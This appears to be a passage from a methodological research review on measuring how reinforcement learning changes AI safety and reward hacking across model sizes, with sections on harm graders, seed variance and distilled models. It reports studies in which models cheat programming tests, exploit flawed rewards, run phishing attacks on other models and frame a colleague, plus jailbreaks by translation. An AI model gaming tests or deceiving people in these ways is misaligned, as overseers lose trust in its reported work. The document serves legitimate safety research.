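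In the second test, each model tried to deceive another model in 200 phishing conversations. Llama 3.3 graded the attacking model's persuasion, rapport and argumentation from 0 to 5.

| Model | Safe answers on AIR-Bench | Phishing conversations without an attack | Average phishing skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9% | 4% | 1.61 |
| R1-70b | 46.0% | 0% | 1.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8% | 0% | 2.17 |
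| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6% | 0% | 2.89 |
| o3-mini | 70.1% | 95% | 0.15 |

V3 and R1 both attacked in every conversation, so R1's 33% higher score reflects only greater competence. On AIR-Bench, R1 gave unsafe answers less often than V3, but if R1's unsafe answers were also a third more useful than V3's, its average harm would be about 5% higher.

A combined score can make a capable model look incompetent. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.15, but it attacked in only about ten conversations. If it scored zero in the rest, it averaged about 3 in those ten, roughly R1's level.

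Zhou and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes unsafe answers more harmful. Their comparisons don't isolate the effect of RL, because R1-70b was trained by imitation rather than RL, and R1 and V3 differ in other parts of their later training as well as in RL.

### Graders that separate refusal from quality

Early automatic graders searched a response for refusal phrases and counted everything else as harmful. The StrongREJECT grader is a language model that first decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. It gives each rating from 1 to 5, and a formula combines them after rescaling to run from 0 to 1:

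score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Souly and colleagues compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, phrase matching overestimated harm by 0.48 and StrongREJECT by 0.01.

The gap between scoring methods is largest when a request confuses the model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Phrase matching counted 96.0% of the attempts as successful attacks, while a Qwen3 model applying StrongREJECT's criteria counted 2.7%. When the researchers read the responses of one model, Vicuna-7B, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

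A newer grader, JADES, does somewhat better. It splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each one. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on two sets of human-labelled responses. JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second, compared with 89.5% and 93.0% for StrongREJECT. JADES's developers created the first set, but JADES also ranked first on the second.

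Graders that gave a single overall verdict did worse. JailbreakBench's grader was right on 85.5% of the second set, where labeling every response a failed attack would have been right on 78%.

A more accurate grader does not remove the floor effect. StrongREJECT's final score multiplies willingness by competence, so a small model that attempts every request but writes nonsense still scores close to zero. Experimenters can avoid this by reporting the refusal rate and the quality ratings separately, since the grader already produces both.

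### When a small model misses the point

Some small models do not understand harmful requests well enough to refuse them for the right reason. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested whether assistants, including Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, understood harmful requests given as audio and whether they refused them.

| | Refused | Did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the request | 7.2% | 24.0% |
| Did not understand it | 6.2% | 62.6% |

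The model was more likely to refuse requests it understood (23%) than those it didn't (9%), but nearly half of its refusals were to requests it didn't understand.

A small model can also look safer than a large one because it misunderstands harmful requests. In *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used harmful requests that made sense only when a model combined several images. Qwen2.5-VL gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time at 3B and 85.6% at 32B. Misunderstandings made up 23.0% of the 3B model's safe responses and 6.0% of the 32B model's, or 5.9% and 0.9% of all responses. Misunderstanding therefore accounts for about 5 points of the 11-point gap in harmful answers.

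Most of the remaining gap came from vague, harmless replies, which Chen and colleagues classify as clever evasion. With a 3B model, it is hard to tell whether such a reply is evasion or the best answer the model can produce. Larger models also did not always give harmful answers more often. InternVL3's rate was lower at 78B (74.3%) than at 8B (77.8%), and GPT-5.1's was only 15.3%.

Language problems can also make a model look safer than it is. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that the study's main judge had rated harmless, from models with 3B to 14B parameters. Of these, 40.0% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

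Some small models refuse harmful requests rather than trying to answer and failing. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on American criminal law, reports that Gemma-2B refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of harmful requests, depending on the attack. When an attack succeeded, the model could write detailed answers comparable to those of larger models. But the benchmark counted every response with the lowest harm score as a refusal, so some of these refusals may be failed attempts to answer.

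That kind of mislabelling probably affected *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025), which tested requests for malicious code. It reports refusal rates of 54.6% for CodeGen-350M and 50.0% for StarCoder2-3B. Both are code-completion models that were not trained to refuse, so many of the responses counted as refusals were probably something else.

Accidental refusals can make RL look more damaging than it is. Suppose a small model refuses 30% of all requests, harmful or harmless, because it is confused. If maths RL then teaches it to attempt everything, its compliance with harmful requests rises from 70% to 100%, even though it never distinguished them from harmless ones. Evaluators can detect this by also measuring over-refusal, the share of harmless requests refused, which falls by the same 30 points.

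### Exploits that a model never finds

A model that never discovers an exploit has a reward-hacking rate of zero, even if it would use the exploit once it knew about it. Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on programming tasks in which a model could cheat the tests in three ways. They then measured both the models' hacking and their knowledge of the exploits.

Each trained model's knowledge was measured on solutions that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. For each solution, the model answered three questions: whether the solution was correct, whether a weak test would accept it, and how it could pass without doing the task. The knowledge score is the share of solutions for which the model answered all three well.

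| Size | Hacking rate | Knowledge score | Hacking rate divided by knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 8% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 7B | 48% | 62% | 0.77 |
| 14B | 65% | 78% | 0.83 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is almost the same at every size. This suggests that the small model hacked less because it understood the exploits less, not because it was less inclined to use them. However, the RL itself taught the models about the exploits, so their knowledge is partly a result of the training. The 7B scores also match those given for a base model, while the 14B model was instruction-tuned, so the two may differ in more than size. Knowledge alone does not determine the hacking rate either, since Llama 3 8B Instruct had a knowledge score of 82% but hacked only 48% of the time.

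A rate near zero can also be temporary, as it was for the chatbots that started with no measured exploitation and ended with very different rates. In Beigi and colleagues' main experiment, some versions of the 14B model hacked less than 5% of the time but had high knowledge scores, and 20 steps later they hacked 37% of the time. Switching to an accurate reward cut hacking from 40% to 3% but left the knowledge score almost unchanged. When the flawed reward returned, hacking reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

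#### Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had trouble getting models to reward hack so that it could study the behavior. *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. In RL runs, mainly on Qwen 3 8B and 14B, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

The researchers then fine-tuned four models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen less than 5%. Qwen was about as able to hack as GPT-OSS but less inclined to, so its low rate was not just a floor effect.

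Qwen 3 4B failed to find many types of exploit, and EleutherAI judged it not capable enough to study further. Its honest attempts also missed unusual inputs, but many still passed because the tests were too weak to catch the errors. These passes counted as exploits, so incompetence can raise a hacking rate as well as lower it.

#### Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues avoid that confusion by using number puzzles, where a program can check both whether the model passed the test and whether it solved the puzzle. With RL alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not, but after it was fine-tuned on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed cheating, the same RL raised its cheating rate above 96%. Its near-zero rate under RL alone was therefore little guide to how it would behave once it had been shown how to cheat.

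Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after the same fine-tuning, but most of this apparent resistance disappeared with a stronger demonstration. When Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 examples and raised the share of cheating to between 5% and 20%, the model reached about 80%.

For ordinary programming tests, the hacking rate is calculated only among solutions that pass the visible tests. Otherwise, a model that failed every test would appear perfectly honest. But this choice can make a weak model look worse. Suppose that in 100 attempts each, a small model produces 2 hacks and 2 honest passes, and a large one produces 10 hacks and 60 honest passes. The large model hacks more often per attempt (10% against 2%), but the small one hacks more often per pass (50% against 14%). Experimenters should report both rates.

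#### SimHack's forecasts

Deng and colleagues dealt with low starting rates of cheating by generating far more answers. Before training, they collected 1,024 answers to each of 992 programming problems, about a million in all. They also counted failed attempts to cheat in the environment where models could write their own tests. SimHack based its forecasts for the 4B model on the resulting starting rates.

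In some runs, cheating never reached half of the answers, so Deng and colleagues recorded the last training step as the onset. For one of the eight training recipes, both SimHack and the estimate from real runs had an error of exactly zero, which would happen if none of its runs reached that threshold. Predicting that a run won't reach the threshold before training ends is easier than predicting when it will. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error rises from 11.3% to 12.9% and the other estimate's from 23.5% to 26.9%, so SimHack is still more accurate.

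### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to score willingness and competence separately. However, competence is measured only on the requests a model answered, and RL may change which requests those are. The solution, as with solvable tasks, is to compare quality only on requests that both versions answered, which Zhou and colleagues did with their pairs of models. This may leave very few requests to compare when a model usually refuses.

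Easier harmful tasks let small models score above the minimum. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a moderately capable model could answer, and for which a person with internet access could write a good response within an hour. But such tasks are a poor test of the most serious kinds of misuse, where a large model's extra competence matters most.

Tests for reward hacking should include several kinds of exploit, because a model's failure to use one is poor evidence about whether it will use another. In the text games by Roth and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B never read the hidden solution file but exploited a planted bug in 36% of its runs. Experimenters can also tell a model to look for exploits, as EleutherAI did, but this measures ability rather than inclination, because a model that cheats on request is following instructions.

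More attempts per request can reveal rare behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues found no harmful answers when they ran Llama 2 7B once on each of 50 requests. With 100 attempts per request, the grader flagged at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. More attempts also give the grader more chances to make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm in 100 attempts.

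Importance sampling can estimate very rare behaviour with less compute. The researcher starts the model off with reasoning that makes an exploit more likely, then corrects for how unlikely the model was to write that opening itself. In a later experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, EleutherAI found that these estimates were initially about 300 to 100,000 times too low. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce cheating code, and the chosen openings didn't cover that kind of reasoning. The trend in the estimates predicted which exploits would become common, but this mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other material.

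Using log-odds nearly removes the false interaction in the first example. On that scale, the small model's measured harm rises by 0.71 and the large model's by 0.80. The increases are similar because each model's competence stays constant, so it multiplies the model's rates before and after training by the same factor. Log-odds do not help when RL changes competence, and they are undefined for a rate of zero. SimHack replaces zero rates with a small positive number, and the result can depend heavily on the number chosen. If a rate goes from zero to 2%, the increase in log-odds is 3.0 with a replacement value of 0.1%, but 7.6 with 0.001%.

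Censored regression can include runs that haven't started cheating by the end of training without making up an onset step for them. Suppose two runs start cheating at steps 100 and 140, and two others haven't started when training stops at step 200. Recording the last two as 200 gives an average onset of 160, which is too low. Censored regression uses only the fact that their onset comes after step 200. It still requires an assumption about how onset times are distributed, and if no run at some size cheats, it can give only a lower limit on the onset time for that size.

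The method works less well for harmfulness scores because a refusal is a true zero, not a small value the test failed to detect. A two-part statistical model fits better, with one part predicting whether the language model answers and the other predicting how useful the answer is.

Finally, experimenters can leave out sizes that fail a competence threshold, as EleutherAI did with Qwen 3 4B. They should set the threshold before seeing the safety results, or they could drop whichever size doesn't fit the trend. They also need to check competence before and after RL, since a small model may pass only after training. Excluding the smallest models removes misleading zeros, but it also leaves fewer sizes to compare and no evidence about how RL affects the excluded models.

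## How much results differ between repeated training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models that behave differently. The seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training problems. If repeated runs at one size differ by ten points, a ten-point gap between two sizes trained once each may be due to the seed rather than size.

### Sources of variation

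A measured score can vary for three reasons. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so one model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Another set of test prompts might be easier or harder. And another training run would produce a different model. If an experimenter trains n models with one recipe and tests each on the same m prompts, k times per prompt, the variance of the average score is roughly

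variance = T²/n + P²/m + A²/(n × m × k)

T is the standard deviation between training runs, P is the standard deviation between prompts, and A is the standard deviation between answers to one prompt. Adding prompts or answers doesn't reduce the error from T. If T is 4 points and a 400-prompt test adds an error of 2 points, the total error for one run is 4.5 points. Using ten times as many prompts lowers it only to 4.0, while averaging two training runs lowers it to between 3.2 and 3.5.

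Comparing the models in a ladder largely cancels out differences in prompt difficulty, because the models normally all answer the same prompts, but it doesn't cancel out differences between training runs.

### Testing one model many times

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models with 1.5B or 7B parameters on maths problems, 20 times each, without retraining them. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between repeats. Scores varied most on AIME 2024, where each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, and AMC 2023, where each of the 40 is worth 2.5.

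The upper figure, 15 points, is too high for a standard deviation. If a model answers 30 problems independently, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed 9.1 points. The 15 points are more likely the gap between the lowest and highest of the 20 scores, which would imply a standard deviation of about 4. That is still large enough to hide most of the effects in this literature if each model is tested only once. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten repeats on such small tests. They also found that one model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, so a ladder experiment should test every size on the same hardware and software.

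Averaging over repeated runs doesn't make a 30-problem test representative. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a model that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is ±16 percentage points with 36 questions and ±4.4 with 500.

Refusals vary too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites evidence that changing the sampling seed or temperature reverses a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts.

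### Repeating the training

Three studies repeated the training itself. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon et al., 2026) used RL to train models on competitive programming. *SD-Search* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) trained a 36B Qwen3.6 model by imitation to reason in Greek.

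| Measure | Training | Runs | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming pass rate, 7B | RL | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Programming pass rate, 32B | RL | 3 | at most 0.5 |
| Incorrect programs on hard problems, 32B | RL | 3 | 0.7 or 3.3, depending on the reward |
| Average of seven question-answering tests, 3B | RL | 5 | 0.8 |
| One test of 125 questions, 3B | RL | 5 | 2.6 to 2.8 |
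| Greek reasoning score, 36B | Imitation | 3 | 4.4 |

Zheng and colleagues varied how strictly the reward tested programs. A loose reward used only small inputs, so slow programs could pass, which is a mild and controlled form of reward hacking. With the strictest reward, which used all the tests, 49.0% of the 32B model's attempts at hard problems gave wrong answers or crashed, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. With a looser reward, the figure was 37.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The overall pass rate was almost the same under both rewards and hardly varied between seeds, so a stable pass rate does not guarantee that other behaviour is stable.

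The pass rates varied less at 32B than at 7B, but the two models came from different families. The failure rates cover only 123 hard problems. With ten answers per problem, sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points, so most of the 3.3-point variation probably came from training.

In the study by Ma and colleagues, the average over seven tests had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across runs. It would have been about 0.5 if a run's results on different tests were unrelated, which suggests that some runs were better on the tests in general. Adding more tests won't average out this difference between runs.

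The Greek runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They used the same 1,000 questions, and the model always chose its most probable next token, so the differences came from training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe this variation as about twice the sampling error of 3.4 points, which seems to compare the full range of 7.7 points with a 95% margin of error. If so, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across runs is about 2.6 times as large.

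The low-scoring run left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs, so formatting accounts for part of its low score. All three runs reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning lengths were similar. The repeat runs led Kirouane and Petrocheilos to drop five conclusions they had already written down.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval extends from about half the estimate to six times it, or 2.3 to 27.7 points for the Greek study.

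### Variation in safety results

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1B Llama model and a 7B Mistral model on harmless instructions, with five seeds for each dataset. In the most extreme case, the Llama model complied with between 73% and 82% of 440 harmful requests, depending on the seed. A nine-point range over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. Random sampling of answers could account for a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so most of the variance came from training.

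Fine-tuning made the models substantially more compliant in every case, so the direction of the effect didn't depend on the seed. But this was imitation training, and results varied less for other models and datasets.

There is less evidence from RL, and some of it shows much larger differences between runs. In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, the two 7B Olmo models trained on invented documents differed by 26 percentage points in how often they framed a colleague, and the two 32B models differed by 10. The averages for the two sizes are 32 points apart, but with only two runs per size, the gap would have to be about 60 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

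The timing of reward hacking also varies. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times on Qwen3-4B, then repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. The median step at which reward hacking took over differed between the two groups by 24% on average, which is the error they report for their estimate from real runs. When they ranked the recipes by that step, the rankings from the two groups correlated at only 0.67. Five runs per recipe therefore gave only a rough ranking by risk.

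### What a two-by-two comparison can detect

In a comparison of two sizes before and after RL, the interaction adds and subtracts the averages of four cells. If each cell averages n independent runs with standard deviation s, each average has a variance of s²/n. Variances add even when the averages are subtracted, so

standard error of the interaction = √(4s²/n) = 2s/√n

With s = 5 points and n = 3, the standard error of the interaction is 5.8 points. The 12 runs leave 8 degrees of freedom for estimating s, so the estimated interaction must be 2.31 standard errors from zero, or about 13 points, to be significant at the 5% level. A true interaction of 13 points would reach that threshold only about half the time, and one of about 18 points would reach it 80% of the time. The main effect of training has a standard error of s/√n, half as large, so an experiment can easily detect an effect of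 training but fail to detect that the effect is larger at one size.

The formula applies when all four cells have separate training runs, for example when the controls are RL runs with the loopholes closed. Many ladders instead use a developer's released model as the "before" measurement. Every run at that size starts from the same weights, so the starting model adds no variation between seeds. If the experimenter tests it thoroughly, only the two trained cells vary, and the standard error falls to s√(2/n). The table shows how large a measured interaction must be to be significant at the 5% level when s is 5 points.

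| Runs per trained cell | Four trained cells | Two trained cells and fixed starting models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The smaller thresholds in the last column have a limitation because each released size comes from a single pretraining run. More RL seeds cannot show whether another 7B model pretrained the same way would respond similarly.

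Verma calculates that when the standard deviation between independent runs (s) is 5 points, comparing two recipes takes 16 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Detecting an interaction across four trained cells takes about twice as many runs per cell. Verma also warns that s should not be replaced by the variation between saved versions of one run or by the test's margin of error, which measure different things.

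In the maths RL results from Cho and colleagues, harmful answers rose by 1.7 points more at 32B than at 7B. With fixed starting models, an 80% chance of detecting an interaction that large takes about 136 runs per model size if s, the standard deviation between runs, is 5 points, but only seven if s is 1 point. The programming pass rates suggest that s is 1 point, while the safety results suggest a value closer to 5.

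#### When sizes vary by different amounts

The calculation also assumes that s is the same at every size, which is unlikely. A 0.5B model that learns almost nothing from RL will probably vary little between seeds, as will any model whose harmful compliance stays near zero. Without that assumption, the standard error is the square root of the sum of s²/n over the trained cells, using each cell's own s. Welch's test allows for unequal variances, but with three runs per size its variance estimates are very uncertain. In the 32B programming experiment, one standard deviation was nearly five times the other, and even that difference could be due to chance.

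### Runs that either find an exploit or don't

Standard deviations can be misleading when each run ends up hacking either almost always or hardly ever. Suppose each run has a one-in-three chance of discovering an exploit, whatever the model's size. With three runs per size, there is a 30% chance that no run at a given size discovers it. If two sizes are compared, there is a 42% chance that one never hacks and the other hacks in at least one run. The size that never hacks would have a standard deviation of zero and look immune.

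For such outcomes, counting the runs that found the exploit is better. If all three runs at one size find it and none of the three at another do, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.10. That is the most extreme split possible, so three seeds per size can't produce a significant result on this test. With four seeds per size, a split of all against none gives a p-value of 0.03.

Some evidence of this kind of split comes from *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which tested ways to keep misconduct learned during RL from spreading to other situations. All but one of the methods failed in at least one seed. The misconduct also appeared at widely different times across seeds, which the averaged curves hide. For example, if three runs each jump from 0% to 90% at different steps, their average climbs gradually.

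The random seed matters less when the model already uses the exploit often before training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56% of the model's answers were hacks before GRPO. This share rose in all five seeds, to 98% on average, since none of the runs depended on finding the exploit by chance.

### The exception at 4B

The Qwen1.5 chat models show why differences between runs matter when comparing model sizes. In Therapy Talk, the larger models generally became less exploitative, but the 4B model ended with a bigger gap between how it treated gameable users and other users than either of the two smaller models. The gap stayed flat for the first half of training, then rose sharply. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that safety training restrained the 4B model at first, and that once this protection failed, its greater ability made it better at exploitation than the smaller models.

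That is plausible, since the 4B model's best-rewarded answers also had the highest rewards in the family, so it had apparently found a strategy that earned high rewards. But the published curve is an average of three runs, and a late jump in one or two of them could produce a similar shape. The 7B and 14B models might have made the same jump if training had continued past step 300. I think the 4B result is better treated as unexplained than as evidence that 4B is a particularly dangerous size.

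The overall trend is more reliable. Eshuijs and colleagues repeatedly drew one of the three runs for each of their 11 models and recalculated the correlation between size and gap. In Therapy Talk, 95% of the results fell between −0.84 and −0.57. In Action Advice, 95% fell between 0.31 and 0.90, so the correlation stayed positive but its strength depended heavily on the seeds.

A single exception matters much more within the Qwen1.5 family alone. If the other four sizes fall in perfect order, the 4B result changes the rank correlation from −1 to −0.7, which is not significant with five models (p = 0.23). Ten more 4B runs to check this result would take at most about 13 GPU-hours, because runs took 15 to 40 minutes on average and a 4B run needed two GPUs. Plotting each run separately would show whether the late rise is typical.

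### More seeds or more sizes

Suppose a researcher can do 12 RL runs, s is 5 points, and the effect of training changes linearly with the logarithm of size. Six runs at the smallest size and six at the largest would estimate the difference between those two models with a standard error of 2.9 points. Two runs at each of six sizes, evenly spaced on that scale, would give a standard error of 4.2 points. The second design is less precise, but only it can reveal a levelling-off or an exception like the one at 4B.

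The benefit of each extra seed shrinks quickly. In *CRAX* (2026), a safe RL benchmark that uses simulated control tasks rather than language models, the average uncertainty interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On some tasks it was still around 30% with ten seeds.

Differences in compute per run also favour uneven numbers of runs. Zheng and colleagues used about 608 GPU-hours for each 7B run and 11,264 for each 32B run on problems without tools. For a fixed total of GPU-hours, the standard error of the difference between two sizes is smallest when the number of runs at each size is proportional to the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the GPU-hours per run. With these figures, the best ratio is about four 7B runs for every 32B run if both sizes have the same standard deviation, and about nine if the 7B model's is twice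 as large. The largest size still needs at least two runs, because variation between runs can't be estimated from one.

A reasonable plan is to train every size two or three times, then run more seeds at any size that departs from the trend. The researcher should judge the exception by the new runs alone, because the original runs stood out partly by chance and including them would make the exception look larger than it is.

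## Whether distilled models can stand in for models trained by reinforcement learning

Few research groups can afford to run reasoning RL on six model sizes with several seeds each. Many instead study the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, six free-to-download models ranging from 1.5B to 70B parameters. DeepSeek trained these models to imitate written reasoning and did not apply RL to them. They reason at length and solve hard problems, so they seem suitable for studying how size affects reasoning models.

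### How DeepSeek made the family

DeepSeek describes the training in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The company collected about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly maths and code. The rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. For each reasoning problem, a model wrote several solutions, and DeepSeek kept only those that were correct and reasonably easy to read. It then fine-tuned each starting model on the whole set two or three times. The average example has about 5,400 tokens, so each model trained on 8.6 to 12.9 billion tokens.

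DeepSeek says that R1 generated the examples, but according to its description of the dataset, the reasoning examples came from a version saved after the first stage of RL. The reward for safe answers came in a later stage, so the distilled models probably learned to reason from a teacher that hadn't yet had safety RL. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) adds that DeepSeek documents no safety training for the distilled models.

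| Distilled model | Starting model | Initial learning rate | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.0001 | 28.9% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.00008 | 55.5% |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00005 | 50.4% |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.00007 | 69.7% |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.00006 | 72.6% |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.00002 | 70.0% |

The model card for *DeepSeek-R1* lists the same starting models. According to the card, DeepSeek slightly changed their configurations and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), so testers should use DeepSeek's own settings.

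The distilled models differ in more than size. The two smallest Qwen models start from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in maths, and the two larger ones start from the general version. The Llama models come from another developer, and only the 70B model had instruction tuning and safety training before distillation.

These differences can outweigh size. On AIME, the Llama 8B scores below the Qwen 7B, and the Llama 70B below the Qwen 32B. Starting models of equal size can also differ in safety. In tests by Cho and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started out giving harmful answers more than four times as often as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

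The family really contains two short ladders, 1.5B to 7B and 14B to 32B, each with one kind of starting model.

### Safety at each size

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six models on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese safety benchmark. The first part uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model recognises risky content, such as discrimination. The second asks risky questions that the model should decline. The published percentages imply that the first part has 1,567 questions and the second has 463. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to the starting models that Zhang and colleagues name.

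| Distilled model | Recognises risk | Change | Refuses | Change | Harmful replies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 54.4% | +2.9 | 59.0% | 0.0 | 7.1% | −8.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 66.5% | −3.5 | 60.5% | −3.7 | 3.0% | −4.1 |
| Llama 8B | 76.5% | +7.3 | 59.4% | −1.3 | 3.0% | −0.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 81.9% | −9.8 | 59.4% | −4.5 | 1.3% | +1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.1% | −5.6 | 62.9% | −0.9 | 0.9% | +0.9 |
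| Llama 70B | 82.6% | −4.9 | 55.1% | +2.6 | 3.5% | −3.5 |

The evidence on whether distillation weakens safety is mixed, though Zhang and colleagues conclude that it generally does. Harmful replies fell in four of the six models, and the average rate dropped from 5.6% to 3.1%. If the answers are independent, a change in the refusal rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so none of the refusal changes is clear. The loss of recognition at 14B is much too large to be chance, and recognition of discrimination also fell in every model, by 2 to 25 points.

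Some of the gains may have little to do with safety. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Llama 8B improved because its pretraining included little Chinese and the distillation data included a lot.

#### Which models came before

A bigger problem with the changes is that sources disagree about which models the distilled ones started from. Zhang and colleagues name an instruct version in all six cases, whereas DeepSeek lists base models for five of them. NVIDIA also names an instruct version on its page for the Llama 8B. DeepSeek trained the models and its two documents agree, so I would trust its list. Outsiders could check by measuring whether a distilled model's weights are closer to those of the base version or the instruct version, since both are public.

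If DeepSeek's list is right, five of the six comparisons are between two models built from the same pretrained model, one that its developer tuned to follow instructions and one that DeepSeek trained to imitate reasoning. These comparisons therefore don't measure the effect of distillation. A base model has little refusal behaviour, so distillation may have made some of these models safer than the base models they started from.

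Only the 70B model has an undisputed measurement from before distillation, and its results after distillation were mixed. It recognised risky content less often, but gave half as many harmful replies. On the English prompts used by Zhou and colleagues, it gave safe answers less often than its starting model.

The distilled models' scores alone provide limited evidence about the effect of size. The 1.5B model gave 33 harmful replies and the 7B gave 14, a clear difference, but there was no clear difference between the 14B, which gave six, and the 32B, which gave four. Recognition of risky content rose by 12 points from 1.5B to 7B and by 0.3 from 14B to 32B. The largest rise, 15 points, came between 7B and 14B, where the starting model also changes from a maths model to a general one. Fitting a smooth curve through all four Qwen models would attribute that rise to size, although the change of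 starting model may explain some of it.

### Overthinking

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the distilled Qwen models with Qwen2.5-Instruct at 7B, 14B and 32B. The models worked as agents and tried to fix real software faults by running commands and reading the results. Overthinking here means relying on internal reasoning instead of that feedback. For example, an agent might plan at length without acting, issue several commands without waiting for the first result, or declare a fault fixed without checking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each attempt from 0 to 10, with higher scores for more overthinking.

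The distilled models had an average overthinking score of 6.7, and the instruct models averaged 5.0. In both families, larger models overthought less. The two families had similar scores at 7B and 14B, so most of the average gap must come from the single pair at 32B.

The small instruct models already had high scores, which left less room for an increase. The instruct models also weren't the starting points for distillation; the distilled 7B, for example, began as a maths model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reasoning training affects large models more.

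R1 complicates the case for using distilled models as substitutes. Cuadron and colleagues found that R1, which did have RL, overthought about as much as DeepSeek-V3. They attribute this to R1's limited RL on software tasks and its very large size. Whatever the reason, the gap at 32B can't simply be attributed to RL.

### Capability and token use

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, used every distilled model except the Llama 8B. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string has an even number of ones, and picking out one element of a list. For each task, they generated 100 problems at each of 12 lengths, from 2 to 500 items. They describe the chance of solving a problem with n items as

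p(n) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here p0 is the success rate for the shortest imaginable problem and p∞ is the rate for very long ones. The scale ν measures capability. A model with twice the ν can handle lists twice as long before its success rate drops by the same amount.

On addition, ν rose from 26 at 1.5B to 364 at 70B, roughly in proportion to size to the power 0.69. Doubling the parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6. The exponent's whole 95% interval (0.53 to 0.85) is below 1, so capability grew more slowly than size.

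Laber and colleagues acknowledge that the different starting models and tokenizers may distort their results. The maths versions at 1.5B and 7B could well be better at addition than general models of the same size. If so, the true exponent for size alone would be higher than 0.69.

Larger models showed no consistent sign of needing fewer tokens for a correct answer. On the list-lookup task, answer length varied with model size to the power −0.03, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.25. Within that interval, a model ten times larger could use anywhere from about half as many tokens to 1.8 times as many.

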